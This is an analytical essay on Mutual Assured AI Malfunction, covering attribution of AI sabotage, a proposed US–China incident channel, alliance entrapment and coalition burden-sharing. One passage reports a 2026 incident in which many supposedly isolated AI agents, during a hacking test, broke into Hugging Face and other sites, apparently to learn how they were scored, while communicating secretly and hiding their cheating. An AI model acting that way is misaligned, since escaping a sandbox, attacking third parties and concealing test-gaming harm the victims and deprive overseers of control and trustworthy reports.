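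Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction are right that anonymous sabotage can deter a project by making success look unlikely. A company that has lost three training runs in a row has good reason to doubt the fourth, even if it suspects four different countries. But proponents also want early sabotage to signal red lines, and an anonymous attack does that poorly. The target may gather that somebody objects, but it doesn't know what would satisfy them or whom to negotiate with.

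The target could also blame the wrong country and start a conflict with it. Russia, for example, could damage an American project, plant evidence pointing to China and benefit from the resulting dispute. In wargames described in a report carried by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were unsure whether a government was behind a cyberattack. Such delay gives investigators time to work. But in the game about Russia, some players were willing to accuse Russia and begin retaliating despite conflicting evidence, because they thought the attack was too severe to wait. One security firm had blamed the Russian government, another had blamed activist hackers, and the National Security Agency had not reached a view.

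The two sides are partly arguing about different things. MAIM can make a project likely to fail without anyone knowing who attacked it, but governments need to know who attacked them to keep the conflict small. A state that sabotages secretly to avoid retaliation makes the conflict harder to contain.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Two incidents in 2026 showed that an attack may have no government behind it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. Its investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian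 government data portal.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an opinion essay in Breakthrough Journal, finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition. Whether that is right matters little to a victim trying to decide if a foreign state is attacking it, because the victim needs to know whether a government gave the order. The agents' behaviour is a poor guide to that, since they communicated secretly and hid their cheating, much as a careful intelligence service would hide its work.

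Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI laboratory instead, investigators there might have found an American company's software in their systems before the company knew what had happened. Chinese officials could reasonably have suspected sabotage. This is an inference, since neither Hugging Face nor Australia is an American adversary and neither intrusion led to an international crisis.

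The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised the same worry in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asking how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents got into sensitive infrastructure. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes cases in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation, and either government has only minutes to judge the other's role. That is far less time than the week OpenAI needed to recognise its own agents.

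Such accidents also make ordinary evidence less useful. Suppose a rival government is behind 90 of 100 intrusions with certain features. Investigators who find those features can be fairly confident that the rival is responsible. If stray agents then cause another 90 intrusions with the same features, the rival is responsible for only 90 of 190, or 47%. A government that still assumed 90% would retaliate against many accidents. If it adjusted its estimate, it would find it harder to punish real sabotage, and saboteurs could plausibly claim their attacks were accidents.

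RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on an exercise about a larger accident, a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played the American president's senior national security advisers. One of their main needs was establishing who or what was behind the attack, because that would shape how other countries responded. The best evidence would often be the records kept by the company that ran the agents. Those records could persuade a foreign government that an intrusion was accidental, but they might also reveal how the company's systems work, and a suspicious government could dismiss them as forgeries.

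These cases are a problem for the idea that sabotage can serve as a message. A state that expects MAIM may mistake an accidental intrusion for a deliberate message. It could conclude that a rival had begun escalating, and respond to an attack that nobody intended.

### What became of the US–China incident channel?

The two governments have taken some steps towards handling such accidents. Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Trump and Xi then agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.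 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

The agreement provides no way to enforce or verify it, and War on the Rocks suggests judging it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that gives rivals a clearer view of each other and lowers the risk of accidental escalation. That standard seems fair, because a channel can help without limiting either country's AI programme, as long as officials know when to use it and trust what they hear.

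Neither point had been settled by 17 November. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Under MAIM the first two could be acts of sabotage, so whether the channel covered deliberate attacks or only accidents would depend on the definition.

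*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a paper from Wildeford and Delaney's think tank, IAPS, proposes a lightweight but formal system for notifying the other side and sharing information. The IAPS researchers consider this relatively achievable, but warn that China may demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the talks promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough and did not describe any progress on the incident channel. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). It is unclear whether the leaders'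 conversation was the exchange they had promised in September or officials held a separate one.

The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent described an understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). It would extend a 2024 agreement to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work. Human control would not have prevented the invented war, since people made every decision in it.

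A working channel could have helped in that case, especially early on. If stray agents had caused the damage, the Chinese official on the line could have offered the agents' records. If the sabotage was deliberate, the official would be speaking for the government that ordered it, so a denial would be hard to believe. The call could still help if Beijing explained what it objected to and what would make it stop. MAIM depends on such conversations, but neither government has said that the channel is for them.

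The line would also have to stay open as relations got worse. The two militaries have a separate set of contacts, and UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that a new working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2–3 November. But Beijing suspended the military hotline in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and agreed to reopen it only in November 2023. If a politician's visit could close a hotline for more than a year, a blackout in an American city and a missile strike on a Chinese one could easily close the new channel too.

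## How could allies be drawn into the conflict?

Advocates of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) say very little about allies. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell allies about suspicious chip shipments, and they warn that the West could lose its lead in AI if China invaded Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a recursion would alarm even the allies of the state that began it. Neither text discusses what an ally should do when its partner sabotages a rival, or how the rival might retaliate against the ally. Alliance theory and the experience of allies in other conflicts suggest some answers, but applying them to AI requires much inference.

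### Entrapment and abandonment

Snyder (1984) argued in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* that when a government reduces its risk of being abandoned by an ally, it tends to increase its risk of being drawn into the ally's conflicts, and vice versa. Firm support makes the government less likely to lose the ally but may make the ally more aggressive, while holding back can keep the government out of the ally's quarrels but may leave it alone later.

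A firm, explicit promise to an ally is best for deterring an enemy, but a weak, ambiguous one gives a government more influence over the ally, which cannot be sure of its help. It is therefore hard for the government to restrain its ally without alienating it while also deterring its opponent without provoking it. In the crisis of 1914, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral, but too late to affect German decisions. Historians disagree about whether a clear position earlier could have prevented the war.

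Suppose Washington is considering disabling a Chinese datacenter and asks Japan for public support. If Japan agrees, Beijing may take the threat more seriously and stop the project. But Washington may also become more willing to attack, and Japan is well within range of China's conventional missiles. If Japan refuses, it may restrain Washington, but it will have to wonder whether Washington would still help it defend the Senkaku Islands, which China claims.

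Scholars have usually expected strong allies to worry about entrapment and weak ones about abandonment. In *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue that a weak ally can fear both at once when its protector's actions endanger it. In the late 1950s Japan worried that American bases on its territory would draw it into a war with the Soviet Union or China, and its security treaty gave it no way to influence what the United States did.

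Tongfi Kim's "Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States" (2011) distinguished entrapment from ordinary entanglement. Lind (2016) explains in *Article Review 52* that entanglement is the pressure to join a conflict that a country would not feel without the alliance. Entrapment is the special case in which the ally's own hawkish behaviour drags the country into war. A NATO member that honoured its treaty after China bombed an American datacenter without provocation would be entangled. It could complain of entrapment if China had bombed the datacenter because the United States had just wrecked a Chinese training run.

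Under MAIM, governments would often disagree about whether sabotage was aggression or self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defence. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese AI project and China retaliated, an ally that accepted this view would think China had attacked a partner that was only defending itself, while an ally that thought the project was harmless would think Washington had started the war.

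### American datacenters on foreign soil

American companies already run datacenters in many allied and friendly countries. In 2025 OpenAI announced large new projects in the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Britain. Host countries want investment and access to computing power, but they take on some of the risk that another state will attack American AI.

Iran has shown that this risk is real. In June 2025, it responded to the American bombing of its nuclear sites by firing missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, it attacked Amazon's datacenters in the UAE and Bahrain with drones, though neither country had started the war. Iran could not easily hit the American mainland, so both times it attacked American property in countries it could reach.

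China might reason the same way. Washington could mistake China's long-range missiles for nuclear ones, as Delaney noted, but China has many conventional missiles that can reach Japan and South Korea. To show it was serious without appearing to start a nuclear war, China might therefore strike an American-owned datacenter in an allied country rather than a more important one in Virginia. This inference is based on China's weapons, not on any known Chinese plan.

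Such an attack would work better as a warning than as sabotage. American companies still do most of their largest training runs at home, so destroying a site in Osaka would probably not stop a recursion. This could change if developers moved training abroad for cheap electricity and quick building permits. The host country would then have a project on its territory that a rival was willing to go to war to stop. It might not know about the project, since a datacenter that serves customers one month can train a model the next.

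### Chip plants and the companies that equip them

Hendrycks and colleagues list chip factories as possible targets of covert sabotage and suggest that insiders could tamper with them. Most of the important factories are in allied or friendly countries. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, although it has begun producing some in Arizona. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-speed memory used with these chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese firms supply other essential equipment and chemicals.

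To slow an American AI project through its chip supply, China would have to harm an ally's most valuable company. The ally would suffer most of the immediate damage, although its only role in the project was selling it chips.

American allies have already been drawn into milder conflicts with China. Under American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2023, and China soon restricted exports of gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers need. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, after American officials raised concerns about its management. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers ran short of parts. These were trade disputes, and the Dutch had their own reasons to act, but the disputes show that a country can face retaliation because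 it controls something both superpowers need.

Taiwan is in the most danger. Hendrycks and colleagues say that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade at 10% or more, and that losing Taiwan's factories would hurt the West's AI much more than China's. If Beijing believed this, fear of an American superintelligence would give it another reason to blockade or invade the island. An invasion would make more sense years before a recursion began, as a way to limit what the Americans could build. It would be a poor way to stop one already under way, because they would keep the chips they had installed.

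As a remedy, Hendrycks and colleagues propose making advanced chips in Western countries, which would reduce Taiwan's value as a target but could also reduce the American interest in defending the island. Snyder distinguishes between direct dependence, which is an ally's need for military help, and indirect dependence, which is its strategic interest in keeping a partner out of an enemy's hands. Taiwan depends directly on the United States, and the United States depends indirectly on Taiwan, partly because of the chips. A fully successful American chip programme would therefore make sabotage in Taiwan less likely, but it would also make the United States more likely to abandon the island.

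### Secret help

An ally can also take part in sabotage by supplying intelligence or access to a rival's network. According to Dutch press reports, an engineer recruited by the Dutch intelligence service helped to get the Stuxnet worm into Iran's enrichment plant. In 2024 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that the Dutch services had known they were helping to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, but that Dutch political leaders had not. If the reports are right, the Netherlands took part in the sabotage without its government having decided to. The details are uncertain, because the reports rely heavily on unnamed intelligence officials.

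Hackers may also use computers in countries that gave no help. In 2016, when American forces were preparing to delete Islamic State propaganda from servers around the world, officials argued over whether to warn the countries that hosted them. A warning would have shown respect for those countries' sovereignty but risked a leak. The same argument would arise over an attack on a Chinese AI project, with much more at stake. If Chinese investigators traced the attack to a server in Germany, they might not believe that the German government knew nothing about it.

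Secrecy also makes it harder for a weak ally to restrain a strong one. Peh and colleagues describe consultation within the alliance as one of the main ways to do this, because the weak ally can explain how escalation would harm it and which actions it could not publicly endorse. But Hendrycks and colleagues favour cyberattacks that leave few signs of intrusion, and governments tell as few people as possible about such operations. Intelligence agencies could consult each other secretly, but that only helps if they tell the leaders who would have to deal with the consequences.

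### When retaliation hits a partner

A partner of the United States appears to have suffered for sabotage it had not carried out when Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's national oil company, was attacked in 2012. On 15 August, a virus called Shamoon erased data on about 30,000 of the company's computers. A previously unknown group, the Cutting Sword of Justice, claimed responsibility. American officials soon told reporters that Iran was behind the attack, and many analysts saw it as retaliation for Stuxnet.

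The claim that Iran carried out the attack is fairly firm, although Iran denied it and the United States never published full technical proof. A 2013 National Security Agency document, which The Intercept published in 2015, described the attack as Iran's. The claim that it was retaliation is weaker. The document connects it with an April 2012 attack on Iran's own oil industry, which also destroyed data and is a closer match than Stuxnet. Iran had other quarrels with Saudi Arabia too. The Saudis were pumping more oil as sanctions cut Iran's exports, and the group that claimed the attack complained about Saudi policy in Syria and Bahrain. The safest conclusion is that Iran, after suffering cyberattacks that it blamed on the United States and Israel, used a similar method against a richer and less dangerous neighbour.

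Albania is a clearer example of a country that was attacked because of a group it hosted. At Washington's request, it had taken in several thousand members of an exiled Iranian opposition group. In July 2022 Iranian hackers disrupted the Albanian government's online services. The attackers said they were acting against the group, and the United States publicly blamed the Iranian state. Albania, a NATO member, broke off diplomatic relations with Iran. It also considered invoking Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but decided against it.

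NATO's leaders recognised in 2021 that the combined effect of several serious cyberattacks might sometimes amount to an armed attack. An attacker that repeatedly sabotaged training runs under MAIM could therefore no longer count on each attack being too small to trigger the treaty. But NATO's members decide case by case and by consensus, so all 32 would have to agree that the threshold had been crossed. Each member may then choose its own response, which doesn't have to be military. A government that was only 75% sure who had attacked an American company would have trouble persuading the other 31.

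America's main treaties also cover different places:

| Treaty | Could an attack on a datacenter in Virginia activate it? | Could an attack on a datacenter in the ally's territory? |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | Yes | Yes, in Europe or North America |
| United States–Japan | No, it covers only territory that Japan administers | Yes |
| United States–South Korea | Probably not, since it is limited to the Pacific area | Yes |
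| United States–Australia | Yes, it includes each party's home territory | Yes |

A mutual defence treaty applies only if governments call the event an armed attack, which they would do much more readily after a missile strike than after a hack. The United States and Japan agreed in 2019 that a cyberattack could qualify in certain circumstances. Neither Taiwan nor the UAE has a mutual defence treaty with the United States. NATO's mutual defence clause also doesn't cover Hawaii or Guam, where a war between the United States and China might well begin.

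Japan would have no treaty duty to fight if China hit a datacenter in Virginia, but the United States would have one if China hit an American datacenter in Japan. Moving American AI abroad therefore creates more places where an attack could trigger a treaty. This may deter China, but it also means that a strike on one datacenter, which China might intend as a limited warning, could oblige the United States to defend an ally.

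### Has entanglement been common?

The historical evidence is fairly reassuring, at least about the United States. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined how far formal alliances had driven American involvement in every US military conflict since 1948. According to Lind, the data contain 188 militarised disputes up to 2010. Beckley found some evidence of entanglement in 18 of them, just under 10%, across five episodes: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo.

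Even in those five, Beckley thinks the evidence for entanglement is mixed, because American leaders had other reasons to get involved or carefully limited their support. He also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which it broke a commitment or stopped an ally from attacking. He attributes the low number of entanglements to loopholes in treaties, a willingness to avoid burdensome promises, and the conflicting demands of more than 60 allies.

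Lind doubts that the number is so low. Beckley counts a conflict as entanglement only if an alliance made American leaders depart from the national interest, but leaders may come to see the alliance itself as part of that interest. In 1950, American officials feared that allies in Europe and Asia would stop trusting them if they did not defend South Korea, yet Beckley does not code the Korean War as entanglement. Lind would also reexamine the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. If these cases were added to Beckley's exceptions, the list would include the worst American wars of the period and the crises that came closest to nuclear war.

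She also mentions a bias in the other direction. The study covers only disputes that the United States joined, so it leaves out wars that an ally fought and the United States avoided. If entanglement was rare even among the conflicts the United States entered, it was presumably rarer among all the conflicts it might have entered.

Beckley studied the strongest member of each alliance, which is a more important limit on applying the findings to MAIM. The United States can usually refuse to help an ally and survive the consequences. Japan and Norway have fewer choices. Lind notes that many Japanese and Australians have feared that the United States would draw their countries into a war, and a count of American disputes cannot show whether they were right.

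Allies may also find AI sabotage harder to stay out of, for three reasons. The first is speed. Weak allies have sometimes restrained the United States, but the cases that Peh and colleagues describe took months or years. During the crisis of 1954–55, Australia, Canada and New Zealand pressed Washington to make Chiang Kai-shek withdraw his forces from islands near the Chinese coast. South Korea tried to calm three nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea by consulting Washington, seeking support from other countries and offering inducements to the North. A government that had a few weeks to stop a recursion might not wait for any of this. But serious cyberattacks take a long time to prepare, so allies could discuss the general policy well before anyone needed to use it.

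Secrecy is the harder problem, because an ally can't object to an operation it doesn't know about. The last reason is that allies host possible targets. Entanglement in Beckley's sense ends with a government deciding to fight, and loopholes in its treaty can let it decline. A country with an American datacenter or a chip factory doesn't get that choice, because it can lose the building even if it declares itself neutral. It took on that risk years earlier by approving the investment, which it probably saw as industrial policy.

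An ally could draw the United States into a conflict. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* sets out the cases for and against American alliances. Critics say that protection encourages allies to behave recklessly. Under MAIM, a protected state with good hackers might sabotage a Chinese project that Washington was willing to tolerate. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States joined in nine days later. This was at most partial entrapment, because the United States had no formal defence treaty with Israel and had itself opposed the Iranian programme for decades. But the Israeli attack probably affected when the United States acted, and may have affected whether it acted at all.

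### Being left out, or left behind

Allies may be just as afraid that the superpowers will reach an agreement without them. In 1962 Turkey was hosting American nuclear missiles, which made it a Soviet target. To end the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy secretly promised Moscow that he would remove the missiles, and he did not tell the Turkish government.

An AI agreement could have a similar result. The dialogue that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 is between their two governments. If it led to inspection rights or limits on computing power, these would probably have to cover American-owned datacenters abroad, and the host countries might learn the terms late. Taiwan would have more to fear, because Beijing could ask for concessions on the island's status in return for restraint in AI. No public account of the talks mentions such a trade, but the possibility alone could worry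 allies.

Washington would have trouble reassuring everyone at once. In Snyder's account, conciliating an opponent can make allies fear abandonment, while confronting it can make them fear entrapment. He thought this problem was milder with two superpowers than it had been before 1914, because the allies had nowhere else to go and the superpowers could negotiate more freely. If the competition in AI is mainly between the United States and China, their talks should be easier for the same reason, but allies' objections would carry less weight because they couldn't credibly threaten to leave.

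Allies might also fear an American victory. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could reshape world affairs "on its own terms", and their argument doesn't limit this to its enemies. If the United States had superintelligence, it might no longer need its allies' bases, chips or soldiers, and so would have less reason to listen to them. Allies have some reason to doubt that friendship would be enough to protect their interests. In January 2025 Donald Trump, about to return to office, refused to rule out using force to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member.

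An ally with these worries could benefit from MAIM. As long as China could disable an American recursion, Washington would have to stop short of a monopoly, and Denmark would keep more of its independence. Few allied governments would say this publicly. Most would presumably still prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance, but an ally might prefer a lasting stalemate to either.

### When does entrapment become common defence?

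An ally is entrapped only if it does not fully share the interest that its partner is fighting for. Hendrycks and Khoja mention loss of control only briefly, but it matters to alliances because it threatens all their members. A Chinese system that escaped its builders would endanger Japan as much as the United States, so stopping it would be common defence. An American system that escaped would endanger allies too. Norway could therefore want someone to stop an American project and still be attacked for hosting it.

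Allies who face the same danger may still disagree about an attack. In a hypothetical example, the United States and an ally both see a 50% chance that a Chinese project will succeed and give China dominance, and each would lose 100 units if it did. A cyberattack has a 40% chance of stopping the project, so it averts an expected loss of 20 units for each of them. The United States sees a 5% chance of losing 300 units to Chinese retaliation, an expected loss of 15, so it favours the attack. The ally is closer to China and easier to hit, so it sees a 10% chance of the same loss, an expected loss of 30, and opposes the attack.

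Suppose the ally comes to believe that a finished project could also escape China's control, and so raises its estimate of the overall chance of disaster from 50% to 90%. The attack would then avert an expected loss of 36 units, and the ally would support it at the same risk of retaliation. Evidence about loss of control could therefore do more to unite an alliance than evidence about China's intentions, especially in countries that have good relations with Beijing. But the ally would want to see that evidence for itself. In 2003 the American case about Iraq's supposed weapons, which turned out not to exist, persuaded some allies but not others.

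A lower risk of retaliation could also change the ally's answer. With the chance of disaster back at 50%, the ally would support the attack once its risk of serious retaliation fell below about 7%. Better air defences might reduce the risk enough, as might a rule that American companies do their most provocative work in the United States. The ally has a strong reason to bargain for these measures before the United States acts, because China may retaliate against it whether or not it agreed to the attack.

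## How could a coalition divide the risks of carrying out the threat?

Allies who agreed on an attack would still have to decide how to divide the work and the consequences. They would need to monitor the rival's AI projects, build and maintain the means of sabotage, and carry out the attack. Afterwards they would have to absorb any retaliation, manage without the trade and chips that the rival withheld, and take the legal and political blame.

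Intelligence and cyberweapons mostly require money and skill, so coalition members can share the burden of providing them much as they would share a defence budget. They can also share trade losses, which can be measured in money. Retaliation and blame are harder to divide, because if one member's city is attacked, the others cannot take on a share of the deaths.

Two precedents, a few draft agreements and the theory of burden-sharing in alliances suggest some ways to divide these burdens. Applying the precedents and the theory to AI sabotage is an inference.

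### Why the largest member usually pays most

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) treated joint defence as a public good, which benefits every member whether or not it has paid. They concluded that allies acting in their own interest would spend too little in total, and that larger allies would pay more than their proportional share.

Suppose deterring an enemy costs 10 units and is worth 12 to a large country and 4 to a small one. The large country would rather pay the whole bill than go without. The small one knows this, so it pays nothing. The University of Warwick's lecture notes *Burden Sharing* explain that the result is worse when no country values deterrence enough to pay for it alone. If it is worth 8 to each of two countries, both would gain 3 by splitting the bill equally. But each would rather let the other pay, and if both try this, the enemy is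 not deterred.

NATO's figures for 1964, reproduced in the University of Georgia's *International Alliances*, roughly fit the theory. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, against 5.5% for West Germany, 3.7% for Belgium and 3.3% for Denmark. Turkey is an exception. It had a smaller economy than Denmark but spent 5.8%, probably because it bordered the Soviet Union. Danger does not explain the American figure. Zeckhauser, in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, recalls that the United States was paying vastly more than its share even though the Soviet Union threatened it less than it threatened the European allies.

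Critics think the theory makes the large members look too generous. E-IR, an international relations website, lists some of their objections: heavy spending gives a large member influence over the others, and that member can use its forces for its own purposes. European governments also complained that much American defence spending had nothing to do with Europe. Allies could raise the same objection under MAIM, because the United States would keep its spy networks and cyberweapons and could use them against other targets. An ally might reasonably refuse to count their full cost as an American contribution.

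The theory needs a larger change when allies must share danger as well as financial costs, because the enemy decides whom to attack and may choose the nearest or weakest member. The United States could pay most of the costs while Japan or South Korea faced most of the missiles. Countries would also be unusually tempted to stay out, because stopping a superintelligence that might escape human control would protect Brazil and Switzerland as much as the countries that carried out the attack.

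### A leader and four allies

In a hypothetical example, a leader and four allies want to stop a rival's AI project. The expected benefit of an attack, allowing for the chance that it fails, is 30 units for the leader and 8 for each ally. Retaliation would do an expected 50 units of harm. If the leader acts alone, it loses 20 on balance, so the rival can ignore its threat. But the five countries together would gain 62, which leaves 12 to share after subtracting the harm from retaliation.

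| Coalition | Each ally bears | Leader bears | Leader's net result | Each participating ally's net result | Would the leader attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | – | 50 | −20 | – | No |
| Four allies | 6 | 26 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Three allies, same shares | 6 | 32 | −2 | 2 | No |
| Three allies, larger shares | 7 | 29 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Two allies, largest possible shares | 8 | 34 | −4 | 0 | No |

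(The net results are what each country would get if the attack went ahead.)

The coalition can lose one ally if the other three agree to bear more, but it can't lose two. The remaining two would accept at most 16 units between them, and the leader needs to pass on more than 20.

An ally that leaves gets its full 8 units if the others make up the difference, whereas it gets only 2 by staying. So leaving is better for it on average if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the others will cover for it. All four can make this calculation, and if two of them leave, the threat fails and nobody gains anything.

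A smaller coalition might hold together better. With only three allies, each knows that the threat fails without it, so it would lose 1 unit by leaving and gain nothing. Four allies could get the same effect by promising to take part only if all the others do. But then any one of them could stop the attack, so the rival would need to win over or frighten only one.

How much an ally gains from success also depends on what the leader does next. Allies who feared an American monopoly on superintelligence might ask the United States to limit its own project in return for their help. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world where threats of sabotage hold back AI, and ask whether credible promises of non-aggression or shared benefits could help states move to a verified agreement. Similar promises from the leader might help keep a coalition together in the meantime.

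### What if the rival singles out one ally?

The allies can agree to bear 6 units each, but the rival doesn't have to divide the harm that way. Suppose it aims 20 of the 50 units at the nearest ally. That ally now loses 12 by taking part, so it needs more than 12 in compensation. The other members gain 54 and bear the remaining 30, which leaves them 24 to give. They could pay the ally 13 and still be 11 ahead. So if payments are easy to make, the rival cannot break up the coalition just by moving a fixed amount of harm from one member to another.

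In practice, shifting harm from one member to another would probably change the total. Nearby allies are easier to hit, so the effort that would do 20 units of damage elsewhere might do 35 to the nearest ally. The total harm from retaliation would then be 65, more than the 62 the members stand to gain, so no way of dividing it could keep the coalition together.

The ally also has to trust the others to pay. An expected cost of 20 could mean a 10% chance of an attack that does 200 units of harm. If the coalition pays only after an attack, it has to promise more than 120 units, because the ally has only a 10% chance of collecting. The ally would want to know who guaranteed that sum, particularly since the guarantors might have been attacked too.

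The rival could also make offers, such as privately promising to spare any ally that stayed out. It would give up very little by doing so. An ally that believed the promise would avoid its 6 units of retaliation and still benefit if the others went ahead.

### Paying for the 1991 Gulf War

The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 separated paying for a war from facing its dangers more completely than most alliances have. The war cost the United States about $61 billion on top of its normal military spending, and other governments covered about $54 billion of that. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait each promised more than $16 billion, Japan $10 billion, Germany $6.6 billion and the United Arab Emirates about $4 billion.

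The largest member, the United States, therefore paid only about $7 billion, or 11%, contrary to Olson and Zeckhauser's theory. But it did most of the fighting, and 148 Americans died in battle. Japanese and German forces did not fight. Japan raised taxes to help pay for the war but got little credit, and Kuwait left it out of newspaper advertisements thanking its liberators. The Japanese government sent minesweepers to the Gulf soon afterwards. Allies who have risked lives may not regard any sum of money as an equal contribution.

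Iraq also tried to split the coalition by attacking a country outside it. It fired about 40 missiles at Israel, hoping that Israel would strike back and the Arab members would leave. The United States sent air defences and pressed Israel not to respond, and Congress later gave Israel $650 million. The United States also forgave about $7 billion of military debt owed by Egypt, whose participation mattered to other Arab governments. Israel did not retaliate, and the coalition stayed together.

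A compensation fund for AI sabotage could copy parts of this. Countries whose laws or public opinion kept them out of an attack could contribute money, which would reduce free-riding. The fund would limit the financial damage to an ally drawn into a conflict by its partner, but it would give that ally no say over the attack. If the leader had to pay for damage to its allies, it would have a reason to consider that damage before acting. To make the threat more credible, members would have to deposit the money in advance, since a rival could easily doubt a promise to raise it later.

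The precedent is encouraging mainly for cases where losses would be small. Iraq's missiles did limited damage to Israel, and China could do far more to Japan. Political blame was also easier to manage in 1991, because Iraq had plainly invaded a neighbour and the United Nations Security Council had authorised force, with China abstaining. If the target were a Chinese AI project, China would veto any such resolution.

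### Dividing the work, or doing it together

NATO has a longer record of dividing roles in an attack that every member hopes to avoid. By outside estimates, the United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, down from a peak of about 7,300 nuclear weapons in Europe in 1971. Americans guard the bombs in peacetime. In a war, if the American president authorized their use, pilots from some host countries could drop them, while other allies supplied escorts and other conventional support. In 2022 Germany decided to spend about €10 billion on 35 American F-35 aircraft, largely to keep its part in the mission.

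A host government can refuse to let its pilots take part in a nuclear attack, but it cannot stop the United States from attacking with its own bombers and submarines. The host also shares the danger, because its bases are obvious targets. The arrangement has lasted for decades, which is good evidence that democracies will accept such burdens in peacetime. It is much weaker evidence that they would carry out an attack, since no host has ever had to order one.

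An AI coalition might ask the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment, Britain to help with intelligence and the United States to carry out a cyberattack. A country with a limited role would be less likely to be drawn into a conflict as long as the rival respected the distinction, but Beijing might blame a country that helped with the attack as much as the one that carried it out. Dividing the tasks also makes free-riding easy to see, because each country is responsible for a specific one.

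The threat's credibility would depend on how easily the coalition could replace a missing member. If only one ally had access to the rival's network, that ally could demand most of the 12 units of surplus in the example, or stop the attack by changing its mind. A second source of access would reduce this problem, but the coalition would have to prepare the same operation twice.

Under joint execution, every member would take part in the attack and publicly accept responsibility. The rival would find it harder to isolate one ally, and no member could benefit without sharing the blame. Each government would have a say before the attack but couldn't easily leave the conflict afterwards. Once the rival believed that every member was committed, the threat would be very credible. But reaching that point would be slow, and each additional government that knew the plan could leak it.

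Allies have struggled to agree on wording even when accusing another country, and they would probably find it harder to admit jointly to sabotage they had carried out themselves. In July 2021, the United States and several partners jointly criticised China over the hacking of Microsoft's email servers. The European Union's statement was noticeably softer than the American one, and described the hackers as working from Chinese territory.

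### Promising to retaliate together

A compensation fund redistributes the losses from retaliation, but a pledge to respond together could reduce them. If a rival expected five countries to hit back instead of one, it might retaliate less. Suppose this lowered the expected loss in the example from 50 units to 35. The members would then have 27 units to share instead of 12.

The pledge could also make entrapment more likely. If the expected cost fell below 30, the leader would gain by attacking alone and would no longer need its allies' agreement. This is a version of Snyder's trade-off between deterring an opponent and restraining a partner. The allies could keep their influence by promising to respond only if they had approved the original attack, but the leader would then have less protection when it had to act quickly.

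Strong wording in a treaty does not guarantee a strong response. The European Union's mutual defence clause obliges members to help a victim of armed aggression "by all the means in their power". But Agosti (2025) points out that the clause gives the EU's common institutions no role once a member has invoked it. France invoked it after the Paris attacks of 2015, then arranged help with the other governments one by one.

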